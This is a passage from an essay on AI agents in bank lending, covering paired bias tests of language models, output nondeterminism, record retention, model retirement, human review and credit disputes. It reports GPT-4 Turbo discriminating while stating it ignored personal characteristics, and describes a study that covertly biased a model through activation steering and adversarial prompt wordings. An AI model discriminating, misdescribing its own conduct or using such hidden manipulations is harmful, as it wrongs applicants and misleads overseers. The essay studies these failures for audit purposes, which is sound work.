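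Researchers can easily mistake this noise for discrimination. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFairBench* that they made this mistake in their first draft. They gave each file six names signalling different races and sexes, and compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores with the gap between two runs of the same file. The first gap was about 2.4 times as big, which they took for substantial bias. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is, on average, about 2.25 times the gap between two, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six scores with two.

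### The mortgage experiment

The best-known paired test of language models in lending is by Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for each combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They gave all 6,000 to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and asked whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

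GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have had the same effect. The gap was wider for weaker applications, at 13.3 percentage points for a credit score of around 654. Before the experiment, the model had generated a statement for the researchers that it relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics.

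Lenders' software doesn't normally receive the applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tried subtler signals of race. They then stated the applicant's race explicitly again, but told the model to "use no bias".

| How the application signalled race | Gap in approvals | Gap in interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| By the applicant's name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
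| By the city | Not statistically significant | 0.06 points |
| Stated outright, with the instruction to use no bias | About zero | 0.14 points |

An instruction to comply with fair lending law worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap.

The gap by name is the most relevant to a bank, because an agent that reads bank statements will see the name. It is similar in size to the gap economists find among real lenders. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* finds that lenders refuse minority applicants 1 to 2 percentage points more often after accounting for observable risk factors, and that unobserved risk explains at least part of this difference.

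The other seven models that Bowen and colleagues tested mostly showed similar patterns. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, gave a usable answer for nearly all of the applications that described the borrower as white, but for only 74% of those that described the borrower as Black, even after up to ten attempts. A test that counted only approvals and refusals would miss applicants who never got a usable answer.

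### Do newer models show the same gap?

When the same loan application is re-run with only the applicant's race or neighbourhood changed, some models treat minority applicants worse, some treat them better, and some show no difference. The largest gaps were in the small open models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, which were given the racial make-up of the neighbourhood instead of the applicant's race. In New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications when the neighbourhood was mostly Hispanic and 34.0% of the same applications when it was mostly white.

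Their results also suggest that a bank can't rely on Bowen and colleagues' remedy. Llama's average gap roughly halved when the researchers told it to ignore the neighbourhood, but rose from 12.0 points to 14.1 when they told it to act as a fair lending examiner. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, saw its gap rise from 4.1 points to 6.8 when they told it to comply with ECOA. The researchers wrote the instructions in a format these models weren't trained on, which may have weakened the instructions' effect.

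In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan test, by contrast, five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants from ethnic minorities by 6 points.

Other tests found no clear effect. Morla and colleagues found no group difference in lending that remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, but they tested lending on only two models with 12 profiles each, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study in which Vohra and Ravikiran committed to 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage before they saw the results, and none showed a reliable difference. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

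The direction of bias can also change from one model to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on pairs of CVs. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) strongly favoured white applicants, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black applicants, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) favoured neither. The study covered hiring, not lending, but a bank should probably not assume that last year's test results still hold after its vendor changes the model.

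### Why identical runs differ

The agent can read the same statement in two ways partly because developers deliberately make language models somewhat random. The model picks each word by chance from the more likely options. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word.

That should make every run identical, but often it doesn't, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit. In most programming languages, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Two runs of the same model may add the same values in a different order, according to *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026). This rarely matters, but if two possible next words are almost tied, the difference can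 decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word.

The order of a model's calculations can depend on how busy the server is, because the server processes requests from several customers in batches. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent one request 1,000 times to a large model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The company traced the variation mainly to batch size and showed that different software could fix it. A bank that runs its own model could use such software, but one that rents a model depends on the vendor to do so.

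Khatchadourian and Franco also measured variation on financial tasks, such as answering questions about banks' annual reports. They ran each task 16 times under each set of conditions. At temperature zero, two small models produced identical text every time, while a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only 12.5% of runs. They conclude that small models suit regulated work better. However, both researchers work at IBM, which makes one of the two consistent models. Also, with only 16 runs, a model that matched every time could still have a true consistency rate as low as 81%.

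They also counted any change of wording as a difference. A bank can accept "income of $2,400 a month" in one memo and "monthly income: $2,400" in the next. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that variation matters only if it changes something the process depends on, which for this loan means the income figure. By that standard, agents may be more consistent. In *ContractBench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks outside finance, 86.6% of the combinations of model and task gave the same result in repeated runs, and a few tasks caused most of the disagreement. A loan agent might likewise read most statements the same way each time but give varying results for a few layouts.

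A bank could look for those layouts by having the agent read every file five times and sending any file with differing readings to staff. That would have given the freelancer an 83% chance of a review by an employee. This check wouldn't help an applicant whose income the agent misreads the same way every time.

### What is the reason for a refusal that could have gone the other way?

In the freelancer's case, the reason for the decision is still her recorded income, because the run that produced it used $2,400. Nobody may be able to explain why the agent wrote $2,400 in that run and $4,200 in most others, beyond saying that the layout made the mistake possible and that it happened in that run by chance.

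The question is harder to answer if the bank drops the scoring model and lets the agent judge the whole file. Suppose the agent approves an applicant with two late payments in 70% of runs, and in 95% of runs once the bank deletes the late payments from the file. Refusals fall from 30 in 100 to 5, so the late payments account for about 25 of every 30 refusals. A letter that gives late payments as the reason would be right for about five in six such refused applicants, but the test can't show which ones.

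I think such an applicant can complain that the same bank would usually have lent to her on the same facts, which is a stronger complaint than anything in the letter. A lending policy can justify refusing or approving a file, but it can hardly justify both. The studies of weather and file order suggest that loan officers are inconsistent too, but nobody can prove it for a single file by asking the officer to decide it 100 more times.

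### What the bank has to keep

If an examiner wants to re-run a January refusal in September, the bank needs more than the application and the memo.

| Record | What it should include for the freelancer's loan |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated version of the language model, and of the scoring model |
| Instructions | The text that told the agent how to work out income, and the lending policy in force that day |
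| Retrieved documents | Her statements and credit report as they were in January |
| Tool outputs | The text that the scanning program extracted, and the score of 0.73 |
| Settings | The temperature, any fixed random seed, and the order in which the agent received the documents |
| Approvals | Who signed, what he had opened, and anything he changed |

Saved tool outputs help locate a fault. If the agent gets $2,400 from the saved text but $4,200 from a corrected transcript of the page, the scanning program probably left something out. No re-run can recreate the loan officer's part in the decision, so the record of approvals is the only evidence of it. Khatchadourian and Franco's test system logs most of these items, including which version of each source document the model used, so that someone can replay a result even after the documents change.

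Regulation B's 25-month retention rule clearly covers her statements and probably covers the tool outputs. The rule is harder to read as covering the agent's settings or requiring the bank to keep a working copy of the model. For most business loans, the period is only 12 months. An applicant has five years to sue under ECOA, so the bank could lawfully delete the records before she files.

### When the model no longer exists

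Vendors retire models on their own schedule. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists November 30, 2026, as the retirement date for the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated September 29, 2025, 14 months earlier. The bank must keep the file on the freelancer it refused in January 2026 until February 2028. If its agent used that version to refuse her, the bank will lose access to the model about 15 months before then. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which is enough time to switch to another but not to examine two years of refusals.

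Other researchers also can't repeat the mortgage experiment's main test on the original model through OpenAI's ordinary service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists March 26, 2026, as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-4 Turbo that Bowen and colleagues used.

A bank's log may name a different model from the one that ran. Make, a company that connects business software, told customers in its help page *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that requests to the retired models would automatically go to GPT-4.1, although the old name might still appear on screen. A bank that copied the old name into its log would record the wrong model.

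The retired model may still exist. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes Anthropic's commitment to preserving its models' weights. But preserving a model doesn't give a bank or an examiner the right to use it. A bank could ask for that right in its contract, or run an open model on its own computers and keep a copy. At the very least, it could run a fixed set of difficult files through the old model before the model is shut down, and save the results.

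### What tests can miss

A paired test can reveal a pattern across many applications, but it doesn't show whether race affected a particular decision. If an agent refuses 85 more of every 1,000 Black applicants than of matched white applicants, a Black applicant who was refused still can't tell whether she is one of the 85. Re-running her own file with a different name would bring her closer to an answer, if the agent hasn't changed since it refused her.

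Test files also tend to be tidier than real ones. A bank that tests its agent only on typed figures won't discover that the agent misreads narrow columns in a scan. Instructions that work in simple tests can also fail in realistic conditions. Morla and colleagues cite a hiring study by Karvonen and Marks in which telling models to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. A test can find the effect of a factor only if the testers thought to change it.

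A test that finds no bias doesn't prove that the model would be unbiased under other instructions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested an open Google model on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and found no gap in approvals. But the model's internal activity differed between the two sets of names. When the researchers amplified that difference and added it back into the middle of the network, nearly all the decisions they targeted flipped. A second language model also found wordings of the prompt that disadvantaged applicants with Black-sounding names without openly asking for bias. An ordinary bank employee is unlikely to find such a wording by accident, but the result is a good reason to repeat the test whenever the instructions change.

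### Who could run the tests?

The bank is best placed to run these tests because it has the agent, the instructions and the files. It may not want the results, since bad ones could help someone sue it. ECOA reduces that worry with a privilege for self-tests, which prevents opponents from obtaining the results if the bank takes appropriate steps to correct any likely violation. The privilege covers tests that create information the bank couldn't get from its existing loan files. Running altered applications through an agent seems to qualify, though I know of no court that has decided the question.

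An examiner can ask the bank to run a test in front of them, and should bring files the bank hasn't seen so that nobody can tune the agent to pass. Cost is a poor reason not to test, since Morla and colleagues' whole set of tests costs less than ten dollars per model, though testing a bank's complete system would also require a safe copy of the system and staff to run it. Finding examiners who can design a fair test may be harder than paying for the runs.

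An auditor hired by the bank can have the same access as its staff, but independent researchers usually can't. They can test the underlying language model, as Bowen and colleagues did, but without the bank's instructions, tools and scoring model they are testing a different system. They also can't simply send the bank invented applications, because it is a federal crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence an insured bank's loan decision. Testers who look for discrimination by loan officers mostly avoid this problem by making enquiries without applying. That works less well with an agent that starts work only when an application arrives, so outside testing will probably depend on banks agreeing to it or officials requiring it.

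The applicant has only one file and no test copy of the system. If the agent's decisions on the same file vary, she could apply again. With a 70% chance of approval each time, she would have a 97% chance of at least one approval in three attempts. This rewards applicants for persistence, which is a strange way to allocate credit. Stewart's proposal to let applicants try out changes would serve her better, although some people would use it to game the model.

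## Do people who contest automated decisions get them changed?

Nobody seems to publish how many refused borrowers ask their lender to reconsider, or how often the lender then approves the loan. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, reports how often it sides with customers, but its loan cases include many complaints that a company should never have lent the money. The best numbers come from a related problem, errors in credit reports. People who dispute those errors often get the record changed, but only a minority end up with noticeably better credit.

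### From the letter to the loan

The freelancer has a strong case, because her bank statements show that she earns about $4,200 a month. There are still at least four points at which she could lose:

1. She doesn't suspect a mistake. The American letter doesn't have to mention that software read her statements, and if she imagines a loan officer adding up her deposits, she will probably assume he got the total right.
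2. She suspects a mistake but can't find it, because the letter says only "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested".
3. Nobody has to listen. She phones the bank, and an employee tells her she is welcome to apply again.
4. Someone listens but trusts the software. He opens the memo, sees $2,400 and two late payments, and confirms the refusal.

Suppose the agent misreads the statements of 1,000 people who should have got loans, and half of those still trying get past each of four stages in contesting the decision. About 63 of them get a loan. The bank could truthfully say that half of its reviews end in approval, even though its mistake left more than 900 people without a loan.

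### Disputed credit reports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, paid researchers to follow people through the dispute process for credit reports. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) gives the results. A researcher helped each of 1,001 randomly chosen people review their reports from the three national credit bureaus and encouraged them to dispute any error that might affect their credit score.

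| What happened | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one potentially important error | 262 | 26% |
| Got a report changed after disputing it | 206 | 21% |
| Saw their credit score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

Of the 262 people who found an error, 79% got something changed, but only 20% moved into a better credit tier, which might get them a cheaper car loan. More than half of those whose scores changed saw a difference of less than 20 points.

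People who dispute errors without help would probably do worse, since the participants had help finding theirs. A changed report doesn't prove that the person was right, because a credit bureau must also delete information it can't verify. The main results date from 2012, and the researchers didn't check whether any lender later approved a loan it had refused.

A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 people who had disputed something without getting it changed. By then, 37 accepted that the bureau had been right. Of the 84 who still disagreed, 38 planned to continue and 42 planned to give up. People abandoned 40% of the dropped disputes because the error didn't matter enough or they had lost interest, and 23% because they lacked time.

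Forty percent also said the bureau had never told them that the item would stay, though some may have forgotten a letter from months before. Of the 56 who recalled a notice, 29 said it gave no explanation. Still, these people had a dispute procedure to use, unlike the freelancer.

Corrections mostly lasted. The researchers checked 202 people's reports again after a year, and only two people found that a negative item had come back.

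### Millions of complaints, and new obstacles

Americans can also complain to the CFPB, which forwards most complaints to the company concerned. Berry's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026) reports that the agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting, according to PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave*. In 2019, the agency received little more than 150,000 complaints of that kind.

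The three big credit bureaus told the CFPB that they had closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with "non-monetary relief", which can mean correcting or deleting an entry, compared with 1.3 million in 2024. The CFPB found that companies define this category differently, and one person can file many complaints, so the 36% of complaints closed this way in 2025 (2.1 million of 5.8 million) is not a reliable success rate.

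On February 4, 2026, the CFPB made it harder to complain about a credit report by adding warnings that tell people not to do so unless they have already disputed the error with the credit bureau. They must now attest that they have done so and that their information is true, according to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. They must also give enough personal information to show they are real people, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*.

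A larger set of changes followed on June 24, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). The CFPB now verifies email addresses and phone numbers, and is considering letting bureaus send back complaints from people who did not file a dispute first. It also said it will stop publishing people's own accounts of what happened, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

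The CFPB blames the surge in complaints on credit repair companies, social media influencers and AI tools, and says it delays the handling of legitimate complaints. Sending people first to the company that can correct the record is reasonable, but consumer advocates say in NCLC's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that the agency offered no evidence of widespread abuse and didn't explain how it would distinguish abuse from genuine grievances.

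NCLC (2026) also points out that the warnings appear before complaints on any subject, including mortgages. This could easily put off the freelancer, who has no dispute with a credit bureau and might conclude that the portal isn't meant for her. If she complains anyway, other freelancers refused by the same bank won't be able to read her account and recognise their own problem.

### The Apple Card

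Some people got a decision changed within days by complaining in public. Apple launched a credit card in August 2019, and Goldman Sachs decided who got one and on what terms. That November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's and that it was hard to reach a human for a correction, according to PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

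Goldman Sachs normally made customers wait six months to appeal, but it reviewed both women's files within days. It raised their limits to match their husbands' and dropped the waiting period for everyone.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the Apple Card for sex discrimination. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and statistically analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Women and men with equivalent credit records had similar results. The department found no evidence of deliberate discrimination, or of neutral rules that put women at an unlawful disadvantage. Couples who share their money can still have very different credit histories, for instance if only one is named on the mortgage.

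The department was more critical of how the bank treated people who asked for reasons. When officials asked, Goldman Sachs could identify the factors, such as income, debts or missed payments, behind its decision for every person who had sent the department a discrimination complaint. It hadn't explained its decisions as clearly to the customers. Federal law required the bank to explain refusals, but not why an approved customer's limit was lower than she had hoped. The department also criticised the six-month wait, since the bank had shown it could review limits much faster.

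The two women got higher limits even though the inquiry later found no discrimination, so winning an appeal doesn't show that the complaint was correct. It also doesn't show that quieter customers would have got the same review. As in the German cases, most people who complained were used to getting credit, so they had reason to suspect a mistake.

The report also contains rare figures on refused applicants who were later approved. In June 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs began inviting some of them to a programme that set steps such as paying off debts and promised the card to anyone who completed them. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled, nearly 5,000 had been approved, and almost a third of participants were on track for approval within weeks. But these people had to change their finances to get the card, while the freelancer, whose finances are fine, needs the bank to change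 its number.

### Does the reviewer just agree with the software?

Even if the bank agrees to a review, the reviewer may not help. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidelines that rely on people to supervise software. Green concludes that most of the evidence shows people can't do this reliably. They often defer to a wrong recommendation, and when they overrule the software, they often make the result worse.

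London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail. People still tend to defer to software after training and explicit instructions to check it.

Green is also sceptical of a right to human review after a decision, because it leaves the injured person to start the process, many people lack the means or knowledge to do so, and the answer may come too late. He thinks human oversight gives the public false comfort and lets managers blame junior staff for a bad system. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that any human oversight it plans to rely on works. A bank could check its own reviewers by planting wrong income figures in 100 test files and counting how many errors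 they catch.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* describes the experiment most relevant to the $15,000 loan. In 2019, Green and Chen asked 732 people to estimate the chance that borrowers would default on real loans, which averaged about $15,000. Each person judged 40 loans. An estimate of *p* scored 1 − (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not, so a perfect forecast scored 1.

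| How the forecast was made | Average score |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.757 |
| Person who saw the model's prediction from the start | 0.802 |
| Person who made a forecast, then saw the prediction and could revise | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.823 |

The model helped people, especially if they had to think first, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. Confident participants were no more accurate than others, and people couldn't judge how accurate the model was. Explaining the model's predictions didn't significantly improve people's scores, although those who saw explanations of the loan predictions relied on the model more when it was right.

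This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a reviewer will spot a bad score, but the participants were members of the public working online for a few dollars. They saw only the facts the model had been given, and couldn't phone the borrower or open a bank statement to learn more.

The freelancer's reviewer has a much easier task. She can tell him where to look, and he can check whether three months of deposits average $2,400 or $4,200 with arithmetic rather than a forecast. Green's evidence would be more relevant if she argued that two late payments should count for less. The reviewer would then have to decide whether his own judgement of the risk was better than the model's, which people seem to do badly.

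### Reviewers with time and information

There is some evidence that loan officers can improve on software's decisions in better conditions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company let software make all its lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought back loan officers. An AI model now recommends whether to lend and on what terms. An officer picked at random then interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

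On loans the company approved in 2024, the officers' changes to the model's recommendations raised profits on average. Officers added more value when their notes included information that is hard to put into a model, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why some cash flows looked odd. They added less when they came from the borrower's hometown, lagged behind colleagues in approvals, or worked at peak hours and around holidays.

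The effects were modest. Scaled to a $15,000 loan, each type of extra information was associated with roughly $30 to $70 more profit, and each sign of tiredness or distrust of the model with roughly $35 to $215 less. The study measured the lender's profit on loans it approved, so it doesn't show how often officers approved someone the model had wrongly rejected, or turned down someone who would have repaid.

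In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), loan evaluators improved on a highly accurate algorithm by overruling it in a small number of cases, mainly where its reasons seemed to contradict each other. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Seeing the algorithm's reasons didn't make them disagree much more often, but it helped them choose the right cases to overrule. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. Lu explained the results in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

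*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company benefited most from having both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. In a randomised experiment with loan specialists, however, Hoong found that a coarse risk signal led to better decisions than either the exact risk score or no AI at all. One possible reason is that an exact number such as 0.73 looks more certain than it is.

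Authority seems to matter too. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers gave some companies more freedom to depart from a machine's advice on how much credit to give customers. On average, those companies reduced their credit risk more than the others did.

None of these studies covered appeals by refused applicants, but their results suggest a sensible way to handle an appeal. The bank could give the freelancer's file to someone who didn't sign the first refusal, and have that person total her deposits before seeing the agent's figure. If the two numbers differ, the reviewer should have the power to run the score again and approve the loan.

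### Feeling fairly treated

A right to appeal can make a refusal seem fairer even to people who never see an appeal succeed. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people a story about Kim, an invented applicant whom a bank's algorithm had refused. They varied whether:

- the bank explained how each fact had counted and what would have led to approval
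- an employee checked cases in which the algorithm was unsure
- Kim could appeal, and if so, how
- the loan was for a house or a holiday

Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and a right to appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer. Having an employee check the uncertain cases did not detectably change their rating of the procedure. Ratings of the procedure predicted people's overall view of fairness more strongly than ratings of the information did.

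Even with an appeal, though, participants didn't think Kim had much of a say. They rated this on a scale from −3 to 3:

| Kim's options | Has a voice | Can influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Send objections and new information to the same system | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a new human reviewer to decide again | −0.65 | −1.30 |

This experiment doesn't show whether appeals work. Kim never appealed, and participants spent a median of less than eight minutes on someone else's problem. A bank that rejected every appeal could have earned the same ratings as one that corrected its mistakes, at least until customers learned how other people's appeals had turned out. So a bank's survey showing that customers like its appeals process is poor evidence that the process corrects errors.

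The story also contained no factual mistake for Kim to find. Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people in a preliminary study what they would want to contest. Twenty-eight mentioned the factors in the decision or their weights, and ten mentioned the fact that AI was used at all. The freelancer objects to neither, since she would be happy for the same model to score her correct income.

In a separate study, Yurrita and other researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes about contesting decisions made by public authorities' AI. The interviewees wanted help making sense of a decision, support in challenging it, and clarity about who was responsible. The FTC's participants had the first of these, because a researcher went through their reports with them, and that may be partly why so many got something corrected.

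### When AI writes the dispute

A chatbot can now provide some of that help for almost nothing. The freelancer could upload her refusal letter and get back a polite request for the income figure the bank used, with a reminder to follow up in a month. This would be especially useful to people who give up because they have no time. But if the chatbot falsely wrote that she had never missed a payment, the reviewer would see the two late payments and might trust the rest of her letter less. She would also be responsible for the false statement.

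Credit bureaus already complain that AI bots send them baseless and duplicate disputes, according to National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*. Credit repair firms often use automated systems to challenge every negative item on a report, hoping to get even accurate ones removed. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center responds that the bureaus put obstacles in people's way and have trouble recognising legitimate complaints.

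Lenders could face the same problem. If a bank gets 100 requests for review a month and spends 20 minutes on each, the work takes about 33 hours, less than one employee's working week. If chatbots push the number up to 5,000, spending 20 minutes on each would take about ten full-time employees. The bank would be tempted to have AI answer the requests, although there seems to be no good public evidence yet on how many lenders do this or how their customers fare.

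An automated answer wouldn't necessarily be worse for the freelancer than a loan officer's. In the earlier example, the agent read her income correctly in 70 of 100 runs, so running her file again would probably get her the loan, while a loan officer who trusted the memo would refuse her again. But if the bank's AI only wrote a reply based on the memo, it would repeat the point about her late payments in more polished wording. And if the agent misread her statements the same way every time, running her file again would repeat the mistake.

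The bank could instead have a different program read her statements, compare the result with the agent's figure and the one in her letter, and send any mismatch to an employee. Form letters that didn't identify an error could get a quick standard reply. That would save a lot of time, but the bank would first have to tell applicants what income it had recorded. Otherwise it would dismiss people whose letters were vague only because the bank's own letter was vague.
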